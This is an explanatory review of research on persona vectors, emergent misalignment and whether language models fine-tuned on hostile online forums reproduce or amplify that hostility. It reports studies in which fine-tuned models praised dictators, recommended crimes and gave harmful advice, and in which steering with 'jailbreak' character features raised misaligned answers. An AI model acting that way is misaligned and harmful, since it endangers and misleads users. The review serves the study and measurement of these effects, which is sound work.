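$$v_\ell = \bar h^{+}_\ell - \bar h^{-}_\ell$$

The persona vector at layer $\ell$ is $v_\ell = \bar h^{+}_\ell - \bar h^{-}_\ell$, where $\bar h^{+}_\ell$ is the mean activation for the rude replies and $\bar h^{-}_\ell$ is the mean for the polite ones. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) defines the vector as the mean of the differences between paired replies, which is the same quantity when every reply has a partner. Steering adds a multiple of $v_\ell$ to the activations while the model writes, to test whether the direction affects behaviour. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies the method to 53 traits in open-weight models.

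The vector can also measure what fine-tuning did. A tester runs the same neutral prompts through both models and calculates how far the average activation moved along it:

$$s = \frac{(\bar h'_\ell - \bar h_\ell)\cdot v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell \rVert}$$

The original model gives $\bar h_\ell$ and the fine-tuned model gives $\bar h'_\ell$, so a positive $s$ means the model shifted toward rudeness. Developers can use the same vectors to screen training data or steer training.

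The choice of instructions is a weak point when the persona is that of a community. If a researcher asks for replies "like a regular on a bicycle forum", the vector captures the model's stereotype of such people, which may be less kind than the real regulars. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared several ways of eliciting the same persona and found that each elicited a different aspect of it.

In the open model OLMo 3, with 7 billion parameters, persona vectors for traits such as malice and rudeness appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Humour developed much later and was still weak at the end of pretraining. Early vectors pointed in a rather different direction from the final ones (cosine similarity about 0.3), but they could still steer the finished, instruction-tuned model. Training on example answers weakened the model's response to the rudeness vector, and later training on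 preferred and rejected answers weakened its response to the malice and flattery vectors. Neither stage removed these directions, so an instruction-tuned model doesn't have to learn hostility from scratch when it is fine-tuned on a hostile forum archive.

### Emergent misalignment and the toxic persona

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the training prompts explained that the same code was for a security course. A community corpus is broader and less uniformly harmful, but emergent misalignment is the most closely studied case of fine-tuning changing a model's character.

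*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same result from training on bad advice. A GPT-4o model trained on incorrect answers about car maintenance suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Theirs had 2.1 million features and used 64 at a time. They looked for features that became more active after harmful fine-tuning, then steered with the top 1,000 to see which changed behaviour. The strongest feature, which they named the toxic persona, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the harmful models suppressed those answers.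 Several other strong features concerned sarcasm, and one responded to scathing reviews.

By their account, adopting a toxic character lowers the model's training loss by making the bad advice in the training data more probable, and the model takes on the character's other traits too. The feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the measured rate of misaligned answers was still zero. That 5% is close to the estimated share of norm-breaking comments left on Reddit after moderation, but the bad data in these experiments was model-written code and medical advice, which may affect a model differently from insults between strangers.

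*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, July 2026) tested whether such a persona is necessary for the effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful training, Nadaf had the model read identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one dangerously reckless and one carefully cautious. Because the answers were the same, differences in the model's activations reflected who the speaker was supposed to be. For each of four subjects, including medicine and code, Nadaf kept the four directions that captured most of the difference. The subspaces for different subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

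Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing the subspace from its activations at every step:

$$h \leftarrow h - UU^{\top}h$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, so the operation deletes whatever part of $h$ lies within it. Ordinary fine-tuning produced 27.7% misaligned answers. With the subspace removed, the figure was 0.0% on all 83 groups of test questions, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Conversely, Nadaf added the persona direction to the original model without any fine-tuning. Misaligned answers rose to 45.4% as the strength of the added direction increased, and at least 98% of responses stayed coherent. A random direction of the same strength had no effect.

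These are strong results for one model, but the removal was not precise. The model also stopped giving the bad advice in its training data, so Nadaf may have removed its capacity to represent a bad character. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after training, misalignment fell by 36%, which suggests that much of the behaviour no longer depended on the subspace by then. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the contrast Betley and colleagues found. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the same code with an educational purpose.

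### Human-written text and model-written answers

Language models generated all of these harmful datasets, whereas people write the posts in a forum archive. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written text, including code, mathematics solutions and 6,000 general questions and answers. It then gave misaligned answers mainly when it had also become incoherent. Among the models that remained coherent, the rate of misaligned answers was below 1%, and the toxic persona feature was barely active. One model trained on harmless Python functions recommended politely asking a neighbour to stay off the lawn and then urinating on it every morning, and answers like this look more like those of a damaged assistant than a malicious one.

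A version of GPT-4o without safety training, by contrast, gave misaligned answers 7% of the time even before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on some harmless human datasets raised this to as much as three times the original rate. Fine-tuning other models whose refusals have already been removed may carry the same risk.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, August 2026) is the study most directly relevant to forum text. It examines where misaligned personas come from and whether human writing can bring them out. The researchers trained adapters on the four-bit weights of four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, much as a hobbyist would.

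Vetter and colleagues first fine-tuned models on model-written advice about medicine, law and security. Models trained on subtly harmful advice gave misaligned answers 16.67% to 35.00% of the time, compared with at most 0.42% for models trained on good advice on the same subjects. Each model gave 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions. A judge model rated every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge criticism that this test is unrealistic and sensitive to the choice of thresholds.

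In an analysis with sparse autoencoders, harmful training strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and "jailbreak" characters (the kind users invent to get around a model's restrictions). It weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity. Steering with a single jailbreak feature made a benign version of Gemma 3 give misaligned answers 62.08% of the time, a higher rate than any of the harmful datasets produced.

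They then searched a million web documents for those that activated these features most. The top documents included blogs and opinion posts about politics or morality, and descriptions of villains from fandom pages. Mockery on almost any topic activated the sarcasm features. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on the top 1,000 documents for each of 23 features, that feature became more active in 21 cases, as expected.

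The behavioural test used 1,000 documents selected for each of three features, and a model wrote a user question for each document. In one version, GPT-4o-mini removed web clutter but kept the human author's content and tone. In the other, it used the document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. The results below are for 1,000 examples at the higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger.

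| Model | Training text | Misaligned | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Human, reformatted | 2.29% | 73.33% |
| Gemma 2 | Model-written | 6.25% | 16.25% |
| Gemma 3 | Human, reformatted | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| Gemma 3 | Model-written | 10.42% | 9.58% |

The 4.58% rate, or 11 answers out of 240, was the highest from human-written text in any of the runs. Raw documents that had not been reformatted did even worse, and the models trained on them often answered a question with something like a web page. The model-written pairs also worked across models. Gemma 2 reached 10.83%, with 5.00% incoherent, on pairs made from the documents chosen for Gemma 3.

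The high rates of incoherence make the comparison less clear, because incoherent answers can't count as misaligned and a model that writes mostly nonsense can give few misaligned ones. Among coherent answers alone, the misalignment rates calculated from the table are 8.6% after human text and 7.5% after model-written text for Gemma 2, and 6.7% and 11.5% for Gemma 3. The best evidence that human documents have little effect comes from gentler runs with 500 examples, where Gemma 3 stayed coherent in about 96% of answers and only 0.83% were misaligned, though a model also learns less of everything from gentler training.

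Control runs with randomly chosen documents helped separate the effects of content and style. Random human documents had about the same effect as the selected ones, with few misaligned answers and more incoherence at the higher learning rate. Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 3.96% of the time when fine-tuned on model-written pairs based on random documents, compared with 10.42% for pairs based on the selected documents. Dark content in the model-written data therefore increased misalignment, but some misalignment appeared even without it.

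Vetter and colleagues suggest that training attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role, and that model-written question-and-answer pairs are an efficient way to specify which persona. Training on a web page about a villain teaches the model to write about one, whereas training on a question followed by villainous advice makes the assistant the villain. Their experiment changed both the structure and the wording, so it can't show which was responsible. *Story Imprinting* hints that structure isn't the only factor, because traits passed to the assistant from narrative stories, which were also model-written.

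The human documents that Vetter and colleagues used were web pages, written for general readers and matched with questions afterwards. They didn't test human writing that answers someone, as a forum reply does. If the question-and-answer structure attaches the persona, a hostile forum archive split into pairs could do more harm than their pages did. If the model-written wording is responsible, the archive would be relatively safe in its original wording, and the risk would come from asking a language model to rewrite it as neat questions and answers. The human questions and answers that Wang and colleagues used did not activate the toxic persona, but they weren't chosen for hostility. Researchers have begun to train on forum text directly, as in *The Moltbook Files* (2026), which compares models fine-tuned on Reddit with models fine-tuned on posts by AI agents.

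### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that talk of an evil persona is misleading. They see emergent misalignment as ordinary generalisation, in which a model applies what it learned most strongly to prompts that resemble the training data. Their measure uses only the activations of the model before harmful fine-tuning:

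$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\big(h(x), \mu\big)$$

$h(x)$ is the activation for a test prompt, and $\mu$ is the average activation for the training prompts. A small $d$ means that the original model represents the test prompt similarly to the training prompts.

One study fine-tuned six models on various harmful datasets and gave them 822 prompts from real users. Answers tended to be more harmful when the prompt was closer to the training data. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the models before this training. These figures are based on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer that gave the strongest correlation, so distance would predict the harmfulness of single answers less well. However, the pattern held across many layers.

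Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data while keeping its content. In a dataset expressing odd tastes, for example, they turned a stated fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos into a line of code returned by a function called `preferred_music_style()`. Across their datasets, the code format led to 52.5% less misalignment on average than advice or chat did. Vetter and colleagues also found that similar content had different effects depending on how it was presented to the assistant.

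The format may also explain a disagreement about whether all emergent misalignment comes from a single persona. Li and colleagues found that the direction of misalignment was similar for medical and financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77) but unrelated for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.48% to 15.28%. Nadaf found that three harmful models had almost the same direction, but all three were trained on advice. However, the subspace Nadaf extracted before training did include code.

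Their case against the persona account rests partly on a comparison with models instructed to be evil. In those models, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was close to zero (−0.08), but it varied widely from model to model. It was −0.66 in Olmo 3.1, almost the same as after harmful fine-tuning (−0.65), and +0.69 in Gemma 3. A persona might also be more active in some contexts than in others, as people's are, and the two accounts would then be compatible. A persona helps to explain which behaviours appear together, while distance helps to predict where they will appear.

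For the bicycle forum, the distance account predicts that the model will most often recommend cleaning before replacing when asked about noisy laptops and dripping taps, less often when asked about software subscriptions, and hardly ever when asked about poems. A tester could check this by calculating $\Delta$ separately for near and distant prompts. An average over all prompts would depend heavily on which ones the tester chose.

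### Whether the persona is consistent

A model that behaves badly on many subjects may not describe itself as misaligned. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on each of six harmful datasets and asked it which description fitted it better, an aligned AI or a misaligned one. It chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, but always chose the aligned one after training on insecure code or on bad legal or security advice. The legal and security models still gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries to more than 90% of the test questions.

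The same split appeared when the models had to pick out their own answers. The financial model recognised 99% of its most harmful answers, but the insecure-code model recognised only 14%. Asking a forum model whether it is a hostile forum member is therefore a poor test, because training may or may not have changed how it answers that question.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, studied how fine-tuning affects the other characters a model can play. They had models take on 100 different personas and rate 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times each. GPT-4o gave one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time before training on insecure code and 73% of the time afterward. Each character's answers also varied more between repetitions, and the consistency score fell by an average of 75% across four model families.

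Costa and Vicente call this persona-model collapse, a loss of the ability to keep characters distinct and steady. They detected no loss of general knowledge. But training on secure code also reduced consistency by 60% and raised GPT-4o's extreme ratings to 48%, which suggests that much of the damage came from fine-tuning itself. If a forum model plays other characters poorly, the cause may be clumsy fine-tuning rather than the forum's content. To tell which, a tester would need to compare it with a model fine-tuned in the same way on harmless text.

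### Predicting how far a persona spreads

If a habit's spread follows a regular pattern, a tester could measure it on one subject and estimate it for others. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested this on five models with two personas, one that gives unsafe advice and one that flatters the user. They varied the training settings and compared how often each persona appeared on the training subject and on other subjects. The two rates followed a nearly straight line after a transformation:

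$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. With made-up values of −0.3 for $\alpha$ and 0.6 for $\beta$, a habit that appears in 50% of answers on the training subject would appear in 38% of answers on other subjects, and one that appears in 84% would appear in 62%.

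For each pair of subjects, models of different sizes and families fell on roughly the same line. When Mukherjee and colleagues left one model out and predicted its behaviour from the others, the median $R^2$, the share of variation explained, was 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe advice. The predictions for unsafe advice are useful but can be far off for a particular model.

Changing the size of the adapter barely altered the slope. Training only the last three layers reduced it for unsafe advice. From medical to do-it-yourself questions, for instance, the slope was 0.37 when only the last three layers were trained and 0.63 when only the first three were. Flattery spread almost completely regardless of which layers were trained, so a model that learned it on legal questions flattered users about as often on financial ones.

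None of their training sets came from an online community. Someone would have to train several models on the same forum archive and fit a line for each new subject to learn whether the forum's thrift spreads as easily as flattery.

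## Whether hostility is reproduced or amplified

A model fine-tuned on a forum where members insult each other will probably insult people too. To find out whether it does so more often than the members, a tester needs their rate as well as the model's. The amplification factor is the ratio of the two:

$$A = \frac{h_{\text{model}}}{h_{\text{corpus}}}$$

$h_{\text{model}}$ is the share of the model's replies that are hostile, and $h_{\text{corpus}}$ is the share of the members' replies that are. Their ratio, $A = h_{\text{model}} / h_{\text{corpus}}$, is meaningful only if the model and the members reply to the same posts and the same judge applies the same cut-off to both. The model amplifies the forum's hostility if $A$ is above 1, reproduces it if $A$ is 1, and is less hostile than the forum if $A$ is below 1.

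Many published figures instead compare the fine-tuned model with the model it started from, as $\Delta$ does. Suppose 4% of replies on a forum are hostile, and fine-tuning on the forum raises a model's rate from 0.5% to 2%. The model now produces hostile replies four times as often as before, but still half as often as the forum's members.

### What the training loss predicts

Suppose that members respond to a certain kind of post in several ways, and that $P_k$ is the share of replies of kind $k$. If the model gives that kind a probability of $Q_k$, its average loss is the cross-entropy, which splits into two parts:

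$$-\sum_k P_k \log Q_k \;=\; -\sum_k P_k \log P_k \;+\; \sum_k P_k \log \frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the members' replies, which depends only on the forum, so training can't change it. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is never negative and equals zero only when $Q$ matches $P$ exactly. The loss is therefore lowest when the model is hostile as often as the members are. Ideal training followed by unaltered sampling gives $A = 1$, so any amplification must have another cause.

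Real training only approaches this minimum, and the loss does little to correct errors about rare conduct. If 4% of replies are hostile, the entropy of the choice between hostile and civil is 0.168 nats. The loss is only 0.013 higher for a model that is hostile 8% of the time, and only 0.008 higher for one that is hostile 2% of the time. A model can therefore fit a forum very well overall and still be hostile half or twice as often as the forum's members.

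A model that has learned the right frequencies can also distort them when it generates text. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) give the example of photographs of healthcare workers, two thirds nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that samples labels with those probabilities preserves the ratio, while one that always picks the most likely label calls everyone a nurse.

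### Low sampling temperature

Temperature settings between these two extremes have a weaker version of the same effect. At temperature $T$, the program replaces each probability $p_i$ with

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Sampling at a temperature of $T = 0.5$ squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which favors the more common behavior. When there are two options, a probability of 0.6 rises to 0.69, and a probability of 0.2 falls to 0.06. Hostile behavior is in the minority on most forums, so a low temperature should make the model politer than the members. On a forum where six in ten replies to beginners are sarcastic, it would make the model more sarcastic than the members.

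This calculation treats hostility as a single choice, but the program applies the temperature to tokens, and the number of different wordings can reverse the result. Suppose 20% of replies open with the same stock insult, and the other 80% are civil and divided equally among sixteen openings, each with a probability of 0.05. Squaring these probabilities gives 0.04 for the insult and a total of 0.04 for the civil openings, so the insult now opens half of all replies. $A$ is 2.5, even though hostility was rare.

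In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) used altered versions of Llama 3 and Qwen to rewrite neutral sentences as toxic ones, and found that the models used a much smaller range of insults than people do. These models hadn't been fine-tuned on a community, so a model fine-tuned on a forum may have a wider vocabulary.

### Overtraining

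Too many passes over the data can make a model's hostility stop depending on the situations that provoke it. Suppose one in ten replies on the bicycle forum is about electric bicycles, and 30% of those replies and 1% of all others are hostile. The overall rate is then 3.9%. If an overtrained model reproduced that average regardless of the question, 3.9% of its replies on every subject would be hostile. $A$ would be 1 over the whole forum but 3.9 for questions about brakes.

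Wald and Pfahler (2023), in *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, found that after more than two passes over the training data, their models tended to write about the forum's favourite subjects regardless of the prompt.

Overtraining doesn't always make a model more toxic. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers trained two models on harmless instructions and, after each pass through the data, measured how toxic their answers to harmful requests were. Average and maximum toxicity both rose for a Mistral model, but the average changed much less for a Llama model. Taori and Hashimoto used overtraining as a remedy. They trained GPT-2 for five times as many passes, until it predicted new text very badly, and then generated text by searching for the most likely continuation. This brought the toxicity of its output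 much closer to that of ordinary sampling.

### Provocative prompts and silent members

Many toxicity tests use prompts designed to provoke. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026), base models tended to answer abusive prompts with abuse, and the instruction-tuned versions did so considerably less. Prompts that permit toxic language can have a similar effect. In the simulated social network of *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025), adding such permission shifted the whole distribution of toxicity scores sharply upward. If a tester compares a model's replies to provocative prompts with a forum's everyday rate of toxicity, the model will appear to amplify hostility even if members would have reacted the same way to the same provocation.

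*Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021) collected 2,000 Reddit threads, half of them chosen because the last comment was probably offensive, and added replies by GPT-3 and by DialoGPT, an early model trained on Reddit conversations. Reddit users agreed with 42% of offensive comments and 13% of inoffensive ones. Both models showed a weaker form of this tendency, being about twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive one, and their replies were less offensive overall than the users' replies.

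Baheti and colleagues suspect that Reddit users mostly don't respond to an offensive comment unless they agree with it. If so, the archive leaves out the most common reaction, silence. For example, if 100 members of the bicycle forum see a post mocking people who ride electric bicycles, 97 might scroll past, two join in and one object. Two thirds of the replies in the archive are then hostile, and a model trained to reply learns that proportion. $A$ is 1 when measured by replies. But the model answers every time, so someone who shows it the post gets a hostile reaction 67% of the time, compared with 2% from a member picked at random. Training on pairs of post and reply can't correct this, because the pairs don't record the members who read the post and said nothing.

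### Votes and missing moderation

Selecting posts by votes or reactions changes the data before training. If 4% of replies in an archive are hostile and these are twice as likely as civil ones to pass the filter, they make up 7.7% of the training data. A model that reproduced this data perfectly would have an $A$ of 1.9 relative to the forum and 1 relative to its training text, so a tester has to specify which of the two is the corpus. The filter would have the opposite effect on a forum that votes insults down. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports a related effect with other preferences. Training on preference data that favoured a certain bias raised the rate of that bias from 10.0% to 21.4% in one model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in another.

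A forum's moderators also keep deleting comments after someone has copied the archive, but nobody deletes what a private model writes. On average this makes little difference, because Reddit's moderators remove so few of the comments that break norms. By the estimates in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, a model that matched what people wrote would break norms only 1.05 times as often as the comments left visible in 2016, and 1.11 times as often as those left visible in 2020 and 2021. The factor would be larger for bigotry, which moderators removed more often, and much larger on a strictly moderated forum. These figures also leave out deterrence, since a member who expects a ban may hold back an insult and a model has no such reason to.

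Removing threads that contain offensive phrases from the training data is a poor substitute for moderation. DialoGPT's developers filtered its data this way, but 179 of its 2,000 replies were still offensive. Only 3% of those offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 66% of offensive replies by Reddit users.

### Posting volume

A model with an $A$ of 1 can still make a forum much more hostile by posting a lot. If members write 1,000 replies a day and 40 are hostile, a bot that adds 4,000 a day, also 4% hostile, raises the daily number of hostile replies from 40 to 200. The share stays the same, but a member who used to get one hostile reply a month may now get one every week. This social amplification depends on how the operator uses the model, as with GPT-4chan's flood of posts, so no test of the weights can detect it.

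The bot's posts may also end up in the next copy of the archive and influence later models. Taori and Hashimoto derived a limit on how far this can go. If a model's rate differs from that of its training data by at most $\delta$, and each round of new data contains $m$ texts by people and $k$ by the model, then under their assumptions the total drift never exceeds

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

When the model writes 80% of the new text, the limit is five times the initial error. In a 13-round test of the loop with GPT-2 at that proportion, toxicity stayed at 14.5% when the model sampled its output and fell to 11.5% when it searched for the most likely continuation. Repeated training on a model's own output therefore does not always increase hostility.

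### Six communities and one base model

Wald and Pfahler's study is the most detailed comparison of models trained on different communities, but it is easy to misread as evidence of amplification. They fine-tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter base model GPT-Neo on six sets of posts, each with 1.5 to 2.8 million examples. Four sets came from Reddit: the stock-trading forum WallStreetBets, several cryptocurrency forums, comments about COVID-19 from across the site, and NoNewNormal, a forum opposed to pandemic restrictions that Reddit later banned. The other two came from the Muslim forum Ummah and the Christian forum ChristianChat. Each example paired a post with a comment on it, and training made two passes over the data.

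They then wrote six templates, such as "What do you think about XYZ?" and "My friends are XYZ", and filled them with words for 15 social groups to make 266 prompts. Each of the seven models, including the original, wrote 50 replies to every prompt, or 13,300 replies per model. One program scored each reply's sentiment from −1 to 1, and another, Detoxify, scored its toxicity. The table shows averages for some of the groups.

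| Model | Sentiment, women | Sentiment, poor people | Sentiment, rich people | Toxicity, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (original) | 0.344 | 0.007 | 0.427 | 0.050 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.236 | 0.172 | 0.258 | 0.177 |
| WallStreetBets | 0.018 | −0.019 | 0.156 | 0.434 |
| COVID-19 | 0.017 | −0.088 | 0.177 | 0.162 |
| NoNewNormal | 0.045 | −0.012 | 0.162 | 0.211 |
| Ummah | 0.214 | 0.132 | 0.247 | 0.058 |
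| ChristianChat | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.335 | 0.044 |

The WallStreetBets model's sentiment toward both women and men fell almost to zero, dropping from 0.261 to 0.017 for men. The toxicity scores for the two groups were also nearly the same (0.434 and 0.421), so the model had become abusive to almost everyone rather than to women in particular. Wald and Pfahler report that nearly all of its replies contained abuse or dealt with banning a user from Reddit. The talk of bans probably came from moderators' notices left in the training data.

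Fine-tuning reduced some biases. The original model wrote far more positively about rich people than about poor people, with a sentiment gap of 0.420. All the fine-tuned models narrowed this gap. The cryptocurrency model reduced it to 0.086, partly by writing more positively about the poor. The ChristianChat model's sentiment toward Christians rose slightly, from 0.300 to 0.316, while its sentiment toward Muslims fell from 0.170 to 0.080. The Ummah model treated Christians, Jews and Muslims about equally.

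The seven models had the same architecture and answered the same prompts, so the differences must come from the training text. No prompt named a community or asked for its opinions. This is good evidence of absorption. But the forums had surely discussed most of these groups, so the study doesn't test whether the attitudes extend to new topics. The study also can't show amplification, because Wald and Pfahler never scored what members wrote in reply to comparable questions. A toxicity score of 0.434 could be higher or lower than that of real WallStreetBets users talking about women. The scores are also averages rather than shares of hostile replies, so they can't be used directly in the formula for $A$.

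### Toxicity from harmless training data

A rise in hostility over the original model may not come from the community. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, trained adapters for six small instruction-tuned models with one pass over Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary requests and answers with no intentionally toxic content. Each model then continued 2,400 prompts, 1,000 of them chosen for severe toxicity, and a hate speech classifier marked the toxic outputs. They could also test the base versions of four of the models.

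| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |

Gemma's rate rose eightfold after fine-tuning on harmless data. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may undo a model's safety training and return it to the rate of its base version. The figures for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 fit this explanation, but the first Gemma's rate ended up well above that of its base version, and Llama 2's hardly changed.

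Hobbyists' models were just as hard to predict. For each of the six models, Hawkins and colleagues tested two popular versions that users had fine-tuned and uploaded to Hugging Face. An "uncensored" Llama 2 produced toxic output 10.0% of the time, up from 6.3%, but a Gemma 2 with a similar purpose reached only 0.8%, up from 0.6%. On the most provocative prompts, Llama 3.1 produced toxic output 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.7% for a version trained to improve its German and 10.2% for a version trained for Chinese. The developers had published no safety tests for any of these models.

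All these runs used a temperature of 0, so they measure only each model's most likely output and may miss hostility that appears at higher temperatures. The results still show why a model fine-tuned on a forum needs a control trained on harmless text before anyone attributes a rise in toxicity to the forum's members.

### Models beside the members' own posts

Few researchers have measured hostility in both a fine-tuned model and its corpus. Taori and Hashimoto did so by training GPT-2 on about 20,000 web sentences to write the second half of each from the first. About 23% of the dataset was toxic, compared with 14.5% of the model's completions, for an $A$ of about 0.63. The text came from all over the web and GPT-2 is very small by current standards, but they measured the change directly and found less hostility in the model's output than in its data.

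*Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment* (Chu, He and colleagues, 2024) compared models with real communities. The researchers collected 2.6 million tweets about dieting and body image and sorted users into six communities by who retweeted whom, including one that promotes eating disorders and one that opposes them. For each community, they fine-tuned Llama 3 on up to 10,000 tweets, mixed with 52,000 general instructions so that the model could still follow requests. Each model wrote tweets on 27 topics, and the researchers discarded near copies of real tweets. As a baseline, they gave the original model 250 of the community's tweets in its prompt.

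For most communities, the fine-tuned model's distribution of toxicity scores was closer to the members' than the baseline's was. That suggests an $A$ near 1. However, Chu and colleagues compared the distributions without reporting rates of hostile tweets, and the conditions weren't fully matched because few of the members' tweets mentioned the 27 topics by name.

The most toxic tweets came from the community that opposes eating disorders, whose members criticise diet culture. A calm tweet about longing to be thin can do more harm to a vulnerable reader than an angry one about the diet industry, but a toxicity classifier scores it as harmless. Chu and colleagues therefore had two specialists label a sample of 360 tweets for harm. The fine-tuned models again matched the communities' mix of harmful content more closely than the baseline did. This result is tentative because the specialists agreed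 only moderately and just 41 tweets fell into a category of harm.

The researchers also gave the models a screening questionnaire for eating disorders. The model fine-tuned on a community that promotes eating disorders scored 45.0 for concern about weight and shape, while the model fine-tuned on the opposing community scored 13.3. Each model answered every question 50 times, and the researchers kept the majority answer. This has the same effect as a temperature near zero, since an answer given 60% of the time becomes the only one recorded for that community. The method helps tell communities apart but exaggerates how uniform they are.

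In a later study, *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open-weight models reply to real posts on X, Bluesky and the subreddit r/politics in the style of particular users. They calibrated the models with different combinations of personal descriptions, sample replies, retrieved posts and fine-tuning. Even with the best combination for each model, the toxicity score was among the three features that best separated models from people on X and Reddit. This ranking doesn't show whether the models were too hostile or too polite.

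The clearest cases of excess hostility come from prompting. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) chose 1,186 people who had discussed the 2024 American election on X, and had six models answer the tweets these people had answered. About 5% of the human replies were toxic. Models given only the user's political leaning rarely wrote toxic replies. When the prompt also included the user's profile and 30 of their tweets, toxicity rose, and Google's models exceeded the human rate. Most models' replies also tended to be more toxic than the typical tweet in their prompt, though this comparison is weaker because the sample tweets weren't answers to the same post.

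Nudo and colleagues call this generative exaggeration and find it in style as well. The rainbow emoji appeared almost 20 times as often in tweets by one DeepSeek model as in real ones. They attribute the exaggeration to training that gives extra weight to striking political words, but the next-token loss has no such weighting, and a model that overused slogans would have a higher loss. More likely, the models exaggerated because they had never been trained to match how often these users used particular words and emoji. The models were given 30 examples and told to play a character, which encourages caricature.

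Other simulations have also exaggerated hostility. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities*, prompted models with users' comment histories and found that the models overstated anger and understated joy. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), a simulated technology forum was more toxic than the real one on Voat, a site similar to Reddit. The researchers attribute the excess toxicity to their use of an uncensored model and their decision to give some characters a tendency to be toxic.

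So far, amplification appears mainly in models asked to play a person, while fine-tuned models are about as hostile as their corpus or less so. None of these studies reports hostility rates for both the model and its corpus when the model is fine-tuned on a single hostile forum. A tester could measure both with little effort by holding back a month of threads, having the model answer each post that a member answered, and giving both sets of replies to the same judge in random order. The sample would have to be large, because even with 1,000 replies in each set, 40 of them hostile, the 95% confidence interval for $A$ runs from about 0.65 to 1.5.

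### Errors in toxicity scores

Almost all of these results depend on automatic classifiers trained on examples that people have labelled. Words for minorities occur often in abuse, so a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of abuse. Wald and Pfahler found that their classifier rated the word "gay" as severely toxic. Replies about homosexual people had the highest average toxicity in all seven models, including the original, but this may be partly because some replies repeated a word from the prompt. Their sentiment program similarly scored "poor" as negative and "rich" as positive, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

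Dialect causes errors too. Wald and Pfahler cite work by Sap and colleagues showing that labellers were more likely to mark phrases in African American English as offensive, and that they did so much less when told about the dialect and the writer's likely background. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the problem to merging all labellers' opinions into one verdict, which erases the judgement of the group concerned, for example about a slur that its members have reclaimed. They collected 40,000 judgements from people in different identity groups on 6,800 posts, and classifiers trained on these judgements outperformed a general-purpose OpenAI model on their test. A standard classifier may therefore rate a friendly forum of Black or gay users as hostile, along with a model that has faithfully learned its speech.

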